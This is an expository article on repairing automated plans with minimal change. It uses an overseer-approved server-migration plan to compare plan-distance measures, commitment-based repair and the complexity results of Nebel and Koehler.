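# Repairing Approved Plans with Minimal Change

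## What an approved plan is and how it fails

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action. The program takes a description of the present situation, a goal and the available actions, and returns a plan. The plan is a sequence of actions, or a set of actions with only part of the order fixed, that should lead from the situation to the goal. Plan repair deals with plans that fail while a system, called the executor, is carrying them out. The world turns out to differ from the description, and the remaining steps no longer work. The executor then needs a new plan, and it often has instructions to find one that differs from the old plan as little as possible.

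Instructions to keep a new plan close to the old one matter most when an overseer, either a person or a checking program, has reviewed the old plan and allowed the executor to carry it out. Strictly speaking, the approval covers only the old plan. Asking for a similar replacement is an attempt to extend that approval to the new plan, and it is not obvious that this works.

In a small example, the approved plan moves a service from one server to another in four actions: copy the data to the new server, verify the copy, switch the traffic to the new server, and delete the old copy. The goal is to have traffic on the new server and the old copy deleted.

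### The classical planning model

The usual notation for such problems comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a problem-solving program for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes at the Stanford Research Institute. The program kept a world model, which was a set of logical statements about the world, and a collection of operators that turned one world model into another. Each operator had a name, a precondition that the program had to prove before applying the operator, and a description of effects in two lists. The add list held the statements that became true, and the delete list determined which statements the program could no longer rely on. All other statements were assumed to remain true, so the program did not have to prove after every movement of the robot that the boxes in the next room had not moved.

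Later planners mostly use a simpler version in which a state s is just the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and every other fact is false. An action a consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts add(a) that it makes true and the facts del(a) that it makes false. The executor can perform a in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the result is the state

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

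A planning problem consists of a set of actions, an initial state I and a set of goal facts G. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if the executor can perform its actions in order, starting from I, and the final state contains every fact in G.

Seven facts are enough for the server. The fact *old* means that the old server holds the data, and *new* means that the new server does. Traffic goes to the old server under *on-old* and to the new one under *on-new*. Finally, *scratch* means that there is free working space, *verified* means that the new copy has passed its check, and *gone* means that the old copy no longer exists.

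| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | old | new | |
| verify | new, scratch | verified | |
| switch | new, on-old | on-new | on-old |
| delete | old, on-new | gone, scratch | old |
| attach extra disk | | scratch | |

The executor could attach an extra disk, but the approved plan does not use that action. The verify action compares the new data with checksums (short fingerprints of the data) recorded before the move, so it can run whether or not the old copy still exists. The initial state is I = {old, on-old, scratch} and the goal is G = {on-new, gone}. Applying the four actions in order gives the final state {new, on-new, scratch, verified, gone}, which contains G.

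The fact *verified* appears only once in the table, as an effect. No action requires it, and the goal does not include it, so in the formal model the plan could do without the verification step. But the overseer may well have considered the step necessary, and may have approved the plan because the check comes before the deletion. If the approval depended on a feature, that feature is an approved property, even if no one wrote it down.

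A list of actions also leaves out what each action is for, which planners record with causal links. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, a description of partial-order causal-link planning, treats a link as a commitment that action aᵢ will supply the condition q that action aⱼ needs, written aᵢ —q→ aⱼ. The link holds only as long as nothing makes q false between the two actions. A partial-order causal-link plan consists of a set of actions, a set of links and the ordering constraints the planner has chosen.

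With a dummy action "start" that supplies the initial facts and a dummy action "finish" that needs the goal facts, the approved plan has nine links:

- start —old→ copy
- copy —new→ verify
- start —scratch→ verify
- copy —new→ switch
- start —on-old→ switch
- start —old→ delete
- switch —on-new→ delete
- switch —on-new→ finish
- delete —gone→ finish

Two links run into verify and none runs out of it.

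### Who proposes, who approves and who executes

Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator from its associated routine. Applying an operator changes a description inside the planner, while running the routine makes the robot move. The overseer reviews a plan after the planner has applied the operators but before the executor runs the routines, so the overseer can judge it only by the states the model predicts.

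*A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues) describes planetary rovers whose plans are generated automatically, because the checks are too complex to do reliably by hand and the rovers are too far away to steer from Earth. A change to a running plan still has to satisfy the human mission controllers and the mechanical and electrical checks on board.

In AI safety, the open agency model rests on the same division of work. Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* proposes that generative models produce a range of plans on request, independent critics help select among them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. One highly capable model could in principle fill all of these roles. Drexler argues against treating a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans, possibly in secret, as the standard picture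 of advanced AI. In his model, other components have to act on the plan, so it must be in a form they can interpret, which also gives people something to inspect. Independent monitoring guides the revision of plans, but the post does not specify how much a plan can change before it must return to the critics. One reader commented that an organisation with so many human parts would decide too slowly, and another replied that AI models could do the evaluating.

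### How plans fail

The classical model assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely, that every action has exactly the effects in its description, and that only the executor's actions change the world. These assumptions rarely all hold outside a computer program. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) say that execution can diverge from the plan because the observed state of the world differs from the expected one or because the goals change. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* adds that the agents' capabilities can also change, as when a tool breaks and an action is no longer available. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which covers repair methods for plans that break large tasks into smaller ones, notes that other agents' actions can also make a precondition false.

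The server plan fails because of the state of the world. Suppose both servers share a pool of storage and the copy uses more of it than the model allowed for. After copying, the executor expects {old, new, on-old, scratch} but finds {old, new, on-old}. The missing scratch space breaks the link start —scratch→ verify. Verification needs that space, and deletion is the only remaining action in the plan that would free any.

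An executor can notice this before it tries to verify anything. It works backwards from the goal and computes which facts must hold now for the rest of the plan to succeed. If g is the set of facts needed after action a, and a makes none of them false, then the set needed before a is

(g ∖ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

The plan needs {old, on-new} before deletion, {old, new, on-old} before the switch, and {old, new, on-old, scratch} before verification. The observed state lacks *scratch*, so the plan cannot finish as it stands. The state does have everything that the last two actions, switch and delete, need on their own.

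### Repair, replan, or stop and ask

When a plan fails, the executor can repair it, replan, or stop and ask the overseer. Repairing means modifying the failed plan until it works again. Replanning means computing a new plan from the current state without regard to the failed one.

Plan repair dates back to STRIPS. Talamadupula and colleagues recount that the robot using STRIPS had a monitoring system, PLANEX, that detected when a plan had failed. If the robot could not simply execute the steps again, STRIPS looked for actions that would return the world to a state from which the original plan could resume.

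Talamadupula and colleagues also give one formula for both repair and replanning. The old plan Π solved the problem ⟨I, G⟩, and after the disruption the problem is ⟨I′, G′⟩. The task is to find a plan Π′ that solves the new problem and satisfies a set of constraints ψ left by the old plan. If ψ is empty, the old plan has no influence on the new one. If ψ calls for similarity to Π, the result is a repair. The set can also contain promises to other agents. Talamadupula and colleagues call all of these cases "replanning", but most of the literature, including *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023), uses the word only for planning again from scratch.

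Repair edits the old plan and replanning starts from nothing, but either can produce a plan that is close to the old one or far from it. Minimal-perturbation repair requires a working plan that is as close as possible to the original, under a stated measure of distance.

Stopping to ask keeps the decision with the overseer, but it only works if someone is available to answer. An engineer moving a server can usually wait an hour for a reply, whereas a rover has few opportunities to communicate and a long signal delay. *Online plan modification in uncertain resource-constrained environments* (Harris, 2015) considers underwater vehicles that spend months at sea with little or no chance of intervention, so they must handle nearly every disruption alone.

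### Reasons for staying close to the old plan

The reason for minimal change most closely tied to approval is that the original plan has already been checked. Talamadupula and colleagues use the term reverification complexity for the effort of comparing an old plan with a new candidate with respect to its execution in the world. This is computing effort for a rover's on-board checks and mental effort for a mission controller. If a repair changes two steps out of fifty, the controller may be able to check only those two and rely on the earlier review for the rest. This works only if the other forty-eight steps still do what they did before, which depends on how the steps interact as well as how many changed.

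Other people may also have come to rely on the plan. In an example from Talamadupula and colleagues, a traveller is to fly from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend arranges to meet her at the airport. She may also have a nonrefundable fare and a deadline in Los Angeles. If a cheaper flight appears, a new plan that keeps most of the old one will probably keep these commitments too. But the friend relies only on the meeting. A different flight that still passes through Las Vegas at the right time would serve the friend, while a small change of schedule could ruin the meeting. Talamadupula and colleagues therefore prefer to state the commitments directly as goals, with penalties for breaking them, rather than rely on similarity to protect them. Babli and colleagues think similarity can still help where agents share resources but communicate little, as long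 as it is similarity in the resources the old plan had booked.

A third reason is predictability. People and machines working alongside the executor have formed expectations from the old plan, and a similar plan should violate fewer of them. This is plausible, though Babli and colleagues remark that the original argument was informal and that no one had tested it in a community of agents.

Another possible reason to repair a plan is to save computing time. Fox and colleagues found that their repair method, built on an existing planner called LPG, could produce plans more efficiently than replanning while also keeping more of the original. Babli and colleagues more cautiously describe the speed as equivalent, and note that, in theory, repair has no guaranteed advantage in the worst case. Speed is a reason to start from the old plan, but not a reason to prefer the closest of several working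 plans once the executor has found them.

### Three repairs of the server plan

The executor has copied the data and cannot verify the copy. How far a repair lies from the approved plan depends on the measure, and whether it keeps what the overseer approved is a further question, but at least three repairs reach the goal:

- **R1:** copy, switch, delete, verify.
- **R2:** copy, switch, delete.
- **R3:** copy, attach extra disk, verify, switch, delete.

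R1, R2 and R3 all begin with the copy the executor has already made. In R1, the executor then switches the traffic, deletes the old data, which frees the scratch space, and verifies the new copy against the checksums. R2 is the same but stops after the deletion, because *on-new* and *gone* are both true by then. R3 adds an extra disk, which is the only action in the three from outside the approved plan. The disk makes *scratch* true again, which gives exactly the state the planner expected after copying, and the executor carries out the remaining three actions in their original order.

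## Measuring how far a repaired plan is from the original

An executor told to change a plan as little as possible can't tell which repair does so until someone defines what counts as a change. Researchers have proposed many measures, and each of the three server repairs is the smallest change, or tied for smallest, under at least one of them.

### Counting actions

The usual measure comes from Fox and colleagues. It treats a plan as a multiset of actions, which is a collection where an action can occur several times but the order does not matter. The distance is the number of actions that occur in one plan and not in the other:

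D(π, π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|.

If the old plan contains an action m times and the new plan contains it l times, that action adds |m − l| to the distance between the plans. A new plan is called "stable" if its distance from the old one is small. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Fox and colleagues chose this word by analogy with control theory.

Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a key. It starts in cell (4,0), the key is in (0,3), and the plan has seven moves, through (3,0), (3,1), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2) and (0,2) to the key. After the first move the agent finds a wall in its way. One new plan goes left along the bottom row to (0,0) and then up to the key. It takes six moves, of which only the last was in the old plan. Five moves are new and six old ones are missing, so the distance is 11. Another plan steps back to (4,0), goes up to (4,2) and across to (3,2), and from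 there follows the last four moves of the old plan. Four moves are new and three old ones are missing, so the distance is 7. No working plan is closer, so a minimal-perturbation repair takes this route even though it has eight moves instead of six. (Both totals include the move the agent had already made, which neither new plan contains. Leaving it out would give 10 and 6.)

In the server example, the approved plan is copy, verify, switch, delete. R2 drops the verification and R3 adds the extra disk, so each is at distance 1. R1 contains exactly the approved actions, so its distance is 0 even though it moves verification to the end.

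So this measure counts R1 as no change. A multiset records how often each action occurs but not when, so all 24 orderings of the four actions are at distance 0 from one another, including orderings that cannot run. Talamadupula and colleagues make the same objection with a two-action plan, where reversing the actions leaves the distance at 0 though the result may be quite different.

Some variants also compare actions but count them differently. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, link two of them to different reasons for staying close to the original plan. The full distance is appropriate when the executor has to explain the new plan to a human supervisor, because both additions and omissions need explaining. If the executor only has to warn other agents that relied on the old plan, it is enough to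 count the dropped actions, |π ∖ π′|. R3 drops nothing, so its distance under this one-sided count is 0, the same as R1's. Babli and colleagues describe another variant, which divides the number of unshared actions by the number of actions in the two plans together. This breaks the tie between R2 and R3, which are at distances 1/4 and 1/5.

These measures are all easy to compute from two lists of actions. They suit an overseer who cares which steps the executor takes but not in what order.

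### Counting changes of order

Edit distance does take account of order. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. R1, previously the closest repair, is now the furthest from the original, with distance 2, because verification has to be deleted from one place and inserted at another. R2 and R3 stay at 1.

Edit distance also has the opposite fault of counting reorderings that make no difference. In the approved plan, verifying and switching do not depend on each other. Swapping them gives copy, switch, verify, delete, which is at edit distance 2, just like R1, even though the check still comes before the deletion. The two changes would be equally large only to an overseer who cares about the exact sequence.

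Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, combine a comparison of sequences with a comparison of results. They first find the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of actions that occurs in both plans in the same order, possibly with gaps. The actions outside it are either missing from the new plan or extra in it. Dividing their number by the combined length of the plans gives a plan difference D̂p between 0 and 1. For the plans A B and B A the common subsequence has one action, so one is missing and one is extra, and the difference is 2/4 = 0.5. The state difference D̂s is the share of all facts in the model whose truth value differs between the two expected final states. The two go into one score,

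PP = 1 − α·D̂p − (1 − α)·D̂s,

where α sets the balance and is 0.5 by default. Identical plans score 1.

R3 scores 0.944, R1 scores 0.875 and R2 scores 0.857. R1 changes the sequence more than R2 does, but it ends in the same state as the approved plan, whereas R2 ends without *verified*. With α at 0.6 instead of 0.5, R2 scores higher than R1. The score therefore depends on how much the overseer cares about the route compared with the outcome, and the default α is a guess at that preference.

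Plan proximity does not turn the set of plans into a metric space, although Patrón and Birch also claim that it does. One requirement of a metric space is that going from one plan to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Take the plans ⟨a⟩, ⟨b⟩ and ⟨a, b⟩, and suppose all three end in the same state. With 1 − PP as the distance, ⟨a⟩ and ⟨b⟩ are 1/2 apart, but each is only 1/6 from ⟨a, b⟩, so going through ⟨a, b⟩ gives a total of 1/3. This matters little for ranking repairs of a single plan. It matters more when an executor repairs the same plan several times, because limiting the change in each repair then constrains the total change less than one would expect.

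### Comparing links and states

*Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) uses distance measures to find plans that are far apart, for instance so that a web service has an alternative that is unlikely to fail at the same time as its first choice. The measures work equally well for finding plans that are close together. They compare plans by their actions, by the states that execution passes through, or by their causal links, and count what one plan has and the other lacks. They can treat these as plain sets, as Fox and colleagues do, or take positions into account.

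In one example, three facts p₁, p₂ and p₃ hold at the start, and the goals are g₁, g₂ and g₃. A parallel plan performs three independent actions at once, each using one p to achieve one g. A sequential plan performs the same actions one after another. A chained plan achieves the goals in the same order, but its second action also needs g₁ and its third also needs g₂. The parallel and sequential plans are identical when compared by their sets of actions or by their causal links, and the chained plan differs from both. When the plans are compared by the states they pass through, the sequential and chained plans are identical, and the parallel plan differs because it goes directly from the first state to the last.

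The distances for the server plan are as follows. The figures for links and states are counts, not divided by the size of the plans.

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions as multisets | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal links | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Visited states | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Comparing causal links puts all three repairs at the same distance from the approved plan. In that plan, the initial state supplied the scratch space for verification. The deletion supplies it in R1 and the extra disk does in R3, so these repairs each lose one link and gain one. R2 loses the two links that ran into verify. The measure correctly gives the harmless swap a distance of 0, since exchanging verify and switch in the approved plan leaves every link in place. But it can only count dependencies in the model, and no link connects verification with deletion. Talamadupula and colleagues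 suggest also comparing ordering constraints that have no causal role. If we count the pairs of actions whose approved order the repair fails to keep, R1 loses two (verify before switch, and verify before delete), R2 loses three and R3 loses none.

Measured by the states it visits, R3 is by far the closest to the approved plan. It passes through all five states the planner expected and adds only the unexpected state after copying. R1 shares the first and last states with the approved plan, and R2 shares only the first. This seems a natural measure for an overseer who reviewed the plan by asking what the world would look like after each step.

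However, this measure is fragile, because two states count as different if they differ in even one fact. Suppose the model had an eighth fact, "extra disk attached". R3 would then share only its initial state with the approved plan, and its distance would rise from 1 to 9, the largest of the three, even though the executor would do the same things. Comparing states fact by fact would reduce this problem, but the result would still depend on how many facts the modeller wrote down.

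The bases also require different information. As Srivastava and colleagues point out, comparing actions requires no information about the problem, comparing states requires a simulator, and comparing causal links requires the preconditions and effects of every action. They found that when they searched for plans with different actions, the plans usually differed in their states and links too. Comparing actions alone would be enough for repair only if the converse also held, so that plans with similar actions had similar states and links. R1 is a counterexample for states.

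### Comparing what the plans mean

All the measures so far can also exaggerate a difference. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for moving crates between depots that are identical except that one uses truck0 and the other uses truck1. Nine of the fifteen actions name the truck, so these count as different, and the distance of Fox and colleagues is 18. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity is 0.25 by actions and 0.79 by states.

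Abdelwahed and colleagues propose comparing when each plan achieves each of its goals, which gives the two plans a score of 1. This measure also distinguishes two other plans that contain the same actions but deliver the crates in a different order. *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* takes a related approach based on landmarks, which are conditions that every working plan has to meet at some point. It concentrates on landmarks that a plan can meet in several ways, and compares how each plan meets them.

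These measures suit an overseer who cares about results but not which truck achieves them. They are less useful when the approval depended on something the goal does not require. The approved server plan and all its repairs achieve *on-new* first and then *gone*, so the order of the goals does not distinguish them. *Verified* is also not a landmark, because R2 reaches the goal without it.

Another way to account for meaning is to let people name the features they recognise in a plan. A travel itinerary, for example, has slots for the stopover city, the hours spent there and the arrival time, and the distance is the number of slots whose contents change. The traveller in the earlier example flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles and meets a friend in Las Vegas on the way. One repair books both flights with a different airline at the same times. Its action distance is 4, because two flights are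 dropped and two added, but no slot changes. Another repair replaces only the first flight, with one that lands shortly before the second takes off. Its action distance is 2, but it leaves no time in Las Vegas for the meeting. The two measures therefore rank the repairs in opposite orders. The slots only help if whoever chose them included the hours in Las Vegas.

Weights let the overseer say that some changes matter more than others. If m and m′ are the numbers of times action a occurs in the two plans, a weighted action distance is

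D_w(π, π′) = Σ w(a)·|m(a) − m′(a)|.

If verification has a weight of 5 and everything else has a weight of 1, R2's distance becomes 5 and R3's stays at 1. R1's distance stays at 0 under any such weights because it neither drops nor adds anything. To give R1 a distance above 0, the overseer has to put a weight on the order of verification and deletion.

Choosing the weights is awkward. Talamadupula and colleagues treat each old action as a soft goal, which the new plan may miss for a penalty. In their experiments the penalty was 1,000 units, the same as for missing an ordinary goal, and they warn that the plans depend on the values chosen. An overseer who could sensibly weight every feature that mattered would already have written down most of the approved properties, and could simply require them.

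### Disruption of the world

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, define a quantity that is easy to confuse with plan distance. The disruption of a plan is the number of facts that differ between the initial state I and the state Γ(I, π) in which the plan ends:

𝒟(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|.

The symbol △ stands for the facts that are true in exactly one of two states. Disruption is the number of such facts when the two states are those before and after the plan. In one example, a truck at C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. If the truck delivers the blue package first, it ends at A. All three objects are then in new locations, and each change of location makes one fact false and another true, so the disruption is 6. If the truck delivers the green package first, it ends back at C and the disruption is 4. Both plans have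 the minimum number of actions.

The definition of disruption doesn't refer to an old plan. Pozanco and colleagues draw this contrast themselves, and have in mind a planner that starts from scratch and should leave its surroundings mostly unchanged. They connect disruption with the problem of side effects in AI safety, where a system achieves its given goal but also changes things that nobody thought to mention.

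For the server, the approved plan, R1 and R3 all have disruption 6. R2 has the lowest disruption, 5, for the odd reason that the measure counts a successful check as a change to the world, since the check makes the fact *verified* true. The measure counts intended and unintended changes alike, and it considers only end states, so changes that are later undone don't affect the result. An overseer who wants the surroundings left alone can reasonably ask for minimal disruption, but this does nothing to keep a new plan close to one the overseer has read.

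### Commitments as the measure

Another approach is to count broken commitments instead of changed steps. William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued for this in "Replanning: A New Perspective", published in the 2005 *Poster Session* volume of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. In the summary by Talamadupula and colleagues, the commitments include ones like the traveller's meeting, deadline and nonrefundable fare. Each commitment the new plan breaks adds a penalty, and the closest plan has the smallest total penalty. Some commitments have to be breakable, since the disruption may have made them impossible to keep.

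Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether keeping a plan's actions also keeps its commitments. They used a simulated warehouse where forklifts and transports carry packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages could fall off, and vehicles could break down and need a tow truck to take them to a garage. The same planning program, SGPlan5, solved 48 problems, four for each number of packages from 1 to 12. It solved each problem in three ways, with a limit of 90 minutes: with no reference to the old plan, with a penalty for every old action it dropped, and with a penalty for every commitment it broke. The commitments were facts involving more than one party that the old plan would have brought about, such as a package being on a transport or reaching a packing station.

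Each method did well on its own measure and badly on the others. Planning from scratch was orders of magnitude faster. The method that preserved actions gave the smallest action distances, whether or not added actions were counted, but it generally broke the most commitments. Talamadupula and colleagues give two reasons for this. Even the most similar plan has to change some actions, and those may be the ones that others relied on. An action that survives may also no longer keep its commitment, because the world has changed.

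The result is strong evidence against using action similarity as a substitute for commitments, because the same program handled all three methods. It is weaker evidence of how serious the broken commitments were. Every violation carried a penalty of one unit, so a forklift that failed to hold a package at some intermediate point counted as much as a package that never arrived.

Listing the commitments also requires knowing them. For cases where agents communicate too little for that, Babli and colleagues use the resources booked in the old plan as a proxy. Their commitment distance compares each action in the new plan with the most similar action in the old one. Each object in the old action scores 1 if the new action also uses it, or 0.5 if the new action uses another object of the same type. A matching action name adds 1. The total is divided by the number of distinct objects and action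 names in the pair, and the result is subtracted from 1 to give the distance for that pair. The plan's commitment distance is the average over its actions.

Suppose the old plan loads a package onto truck0 with a certain driver at a certain location, and the new plan does the same with truck2. The package, driver and location score 1 each, the truck scores 0.5, and the matching action name adds 1, for a total of 4.5. There are five distinct objects and one action name, so the distance is 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25. For the whole delivery, a repair that changes only the truck has a commitment distance of 0.270, and one that changes both the truck and the driver has 0.457. The action distance is 10 for both repairs because the truck is a parameter of every action.

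However, the distance is averaged only over the actions in the new plan, so leaving out an old action does not increase the distance. The server actions name no objects, but if we apply the formula to them as they stand, R1 and R2 have a distance of 0 and R3 has a distance of 0.2 because of the disk. Redundant actions that resemble old ones can also lower the average, and Babli and colleagues found that a search guided only by this distance sometimes added such actions. Their planner therefore alternates between this criterion and one that favours short plans.

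In another of their examples, agent A plans to drive a van from one city to another and announces that the van will be there at time 500. Agent B plans to take it on to a village that trucks cannot reach. Then A loses its driver and finds the van in a nearby village instead of the first city. Another driver is available, and so is a truck. Using the truck gives an action distance of 10, while fetching the van takes four more actions and gives 14. But the commitment distance is larger for the truck, at 0.57 compared with 0.40 for the van. If A takes the truck, B's plan fails and B loses 368 time units going to fetch the van. If A fetches the van, A finishes 88 units later than it would have with the truck, but still before time 500, so B is unaffected.

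Babli and colleagues ran 20 random trials in each of three settings: deliveries, rovers that share cameras and sampling tools, and robots that share keys and batteries. In each trial, agent A's plan failed, and they recorded how A's new plan affected agent B. The time losses below are averages.

| Setting and method | Trials in which B's plan failed | Time lost by B | Time lost by A |
|---|---|---|---|
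| Deliveries, replanning | 17 | 415.6 | 34.7 |
| Deliveries, stability repair | 16 | 745.8 | 53.5 |
| Deliveries, commitment repair | 7 | 94.5 | 134.4 |
| Rovers, replanning | 12 | 14.1 | 2 |
| Rovers, stability repair | 12 | 15.6 | 2 |
| Rovers, commitment repair | 12 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Robots, replanning | 13 | 333.3 | 20 |
| Robots, stability repair | 13 | 333.3 | 20 |
| Robots, commitment repair | 0 | 0 | 65 |

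Commitment repair prevented most of B's losses in every setting. It made A's plans longer, but the two agents together still lost less time than under stability repair or replanning from scratch. Stability repair was no better for B than replanning from scratch, and considerably worse in the deliveries.

These figures make the commitment distance look somewhat better than it is. Babli and colleagues designed the settings so that one agent's repair could disrupt the other, and each method ran on a different planning program, so part of the difference may come from the programs. With the robots, stability repair and replanning gave the same time losses in all 20 trials, which suggests that preferring the old actions had little effect there. The distances in the van example follow directly from the plans and do not depend on any of these programs. In that example, an executor that minimized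 the number of changed actions would take the truck and leave B stranded.

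## How hard it is to find the closest repair

A person can list the sensible repairs of the four-step server plan in a few minutes. For longer plans, the executor needs an algorithm, but the algorithm's running time may grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish in practice. Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly this running time grows.

### P, NP and PSPACE

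The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on inputs of size n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the questions where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take far longer. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

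Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe the three classes differ, but no one has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them, so even writing the plan down can take exponential time. This is one reason to think planning is harder than the problems in NP.

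### Minimal change as a yes-or-no question

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, study a question they call MODSAT. The input is a new planning problem, an old plan that solved another problem with the same facts and actions, and a number k. Does the new problem have a solution that keeps at least k steps of the old plan? Nebel and Koehler call modification "conservative" if it has to keep as many steps as possible. They define three variants, which differ in what counts as keeping a step:

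- **MODDEL:** the planner may delete steps from the old plan and add new ones before and after what remains, but not in between.
- **MODDELINS:** the planner may also insert new steps in the middle.
- **MODMIX:** the order does not matter, and k counts the actions that the two plans share as multisets.

If we count the copy already made as a kept step, the server repairs keep the following numbers of the four approved steps:

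| Variant | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODDEL | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MODDELINS | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MODMIX | 4 | 3 | 4 |

R3 keeps only three steps under MODDEL because the extra disk comes between copying and the other approved actions. None of the variants penalises additions, so a repair that adds a hundred steps does as well as one that adds one. MODMIX therefore corresponds to the one-sided count of dropped actions. Like the distance of Fox and colleagues, it ignores order, but their distance also counts additions.

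### Modifying a plan is never easier than making one

Nebel and Koehler prove in Proposition 1 that modifying a plan is at least as hard as planning from scratch, whatever restrictions are placed on the planning problems. Their proof uses an empty old plan and sets k, the minimum number of old steps to keep, to 0. Any solution then keeps enough steps, so MODSAT becomes the ordinary question of whether a plan exists.

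In the general case, modification is no harder than planning, since MODSAT is also PSPACE-complete (Proposition 2). To show that polynomial memory is enough, Nebel and Koehler describe a procedure that guesses which k old steps to keep and then guesses the new plan one action at a time. It stores only the current state, its place among the kept steps and a counter, rather than the whole plan. Guessing does not enlarge PSPACE, because an ordinary algorithm can try all the guesses one after another and reuse the memory. Similarly, if a restricted kind of planning is NP-complete, so is the corresponding kind of modification (Theorem 3).

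*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) studies minimal changes to the planning problem instead of the plan. The task is to make the fewest edits to the problem, for instance to its initial state or goal, so that it has the desired kind of plan. Most versions of this task are also PSPACE-complete.

### Where keeping steps adds difficulty

Nebel and Koehler prove that requiring minimal change can make an easy planning problem hard, a question the results above leave open. For one restricted form of planning, planning itself takes polynomial time, but MODDEL and MODDELINS are NP-complete (Theorem 4). They prove this by turning any SAT formula into a repair problem.

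One example uses the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". Four facts hold at the start: x may be true, x may be false, y may be true, and y may be false. The old plan has seven steps. The first four each remove one of these facts, and the last three each turn on a switch. Each switch can be turned on only once and can't be turned off. The new goal is to have all three switches on, a value recorded for each variable, and both halves of the formula confirmed. Recording that x is true, or using it to confirm "x or y", requires the fact that x may be true. Every recording or confirming step also requires all three switches to be on.

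A planner that ignores the old plan solves this immediately. It turns on the switches, leaves all four facts in place and confirms everything, even though the facts allow x to be both true and false.

The planner must now keep at least five of the seven old steps in their order, so it can drop at most two. To do the recording before the removals, it would have to turn on the switches early and drop all three switch steps from their old position, which is one too many. The recording therefore comes after the removals, and for each variable the planner has to drop one of the two removals or no value will be left to record. This uses up the two allowed drops, so each variable has exactly one possible value, and the planner can confirm both halves only if these values make the formula true. Keeping x true and y false works here. With m variables, the old plan has 3m + 1 steps, and a repair that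 keeps 2m + 1 of them exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

All the difficulty comes from choosing which steps to drop. Nebel and Koehler compare the problem with belief revision, where changing a theory as little as possible is usually harder than ordinary deduction.

Theorem 4 holds even for small disruptions, where the initial state stays the same and the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact (Theorem 5). The proof adds a fact "done" and an action that makes it true once the planner has recorded and confirmed everything. The new goal is the old goal plus "done". Nebel and Koehler say their results also cover cases where the initial states differ by one fact, as when *scratch* is missing from the server's state.

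Computing the largest part of the old plan that some solution can keep is also PSPACE-hard (Corollary 7). Finding this part requires knowing whether the missing pieces can be filled in, which is itself a planning problem, so an executor can't count on finding it quickly and then planning only those pieces. Nebel and Koehler use this result to criticize PRIAR, a system that its designers, Kambhampati and Hendler, described as modifying plans minimally. PRIAR selects the part to reuse in polynomial time, so unless P equals PSPACE it cannot always select the largest part.

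### When order does not matter

The SAT construction fails for MODMIX because, when order is irrelevant, the planner can turn on the switches first, confirm everything, and do the removals last, which keeps all seven steps. Nebel and Koehler report finding no polynomial planning problem for which MODMIX becomes NP-complete.

This is only a failure to find an example, and it is little reassurance, because examples do exist if the restriction can apply to the goal as well as to the actions. Suppose that deleting the old server's data freed no space and there were no extra disk. The executor could then get scratch space only by rearranging other data on a nearly full storage system, which can be as hard as any planning problem. It could still reach the goal at once by switching and deleting, as in R2. But to find out whether any working plan includes verification at any point, it would have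 to solve the rearrangement problem.

Fox and colleagues' distance counts added steps, which creates another difficulty. Suppose a warehouse has two cranes for stacking crates, the approved plan uses only crane A, and crane A breaks down. Every working plan drops all the old steps, so the closest repair is the plan with the fewest new steps. Planners can find a working plan in polynomial time, but Gupta and Nau proved in 1992 that finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

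For this distance, *Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) translates the search for the closest repair into an ordinary planning problem with action costs, where a lowest-cost plan gives the closest repair. The translation adds facts and actions only in proportion to the old plan's length, so in the worst case, finding the closest repair is about as hard as finding a lowest-cost plan.

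### Using the old plan only as a hint

In the worst case, an executor also gains nothing by giving up on keeping the most steps and using the old plan only to speed up the search. Suppose an algorithm could quickly adapt any plan to a goal with one more fact. A planner could then plan quickly from scratch by starting with an empty plan and an empty goal, adding the goal facts one at a time, and calling the algorithm after each addition. Nebel and Koehler use this argument to show that adapting a plan to a slightly different goal is as hard as planning from scratch, with or without the requirement to keep as much of the old plan as possible (Theorems 6 and 8).

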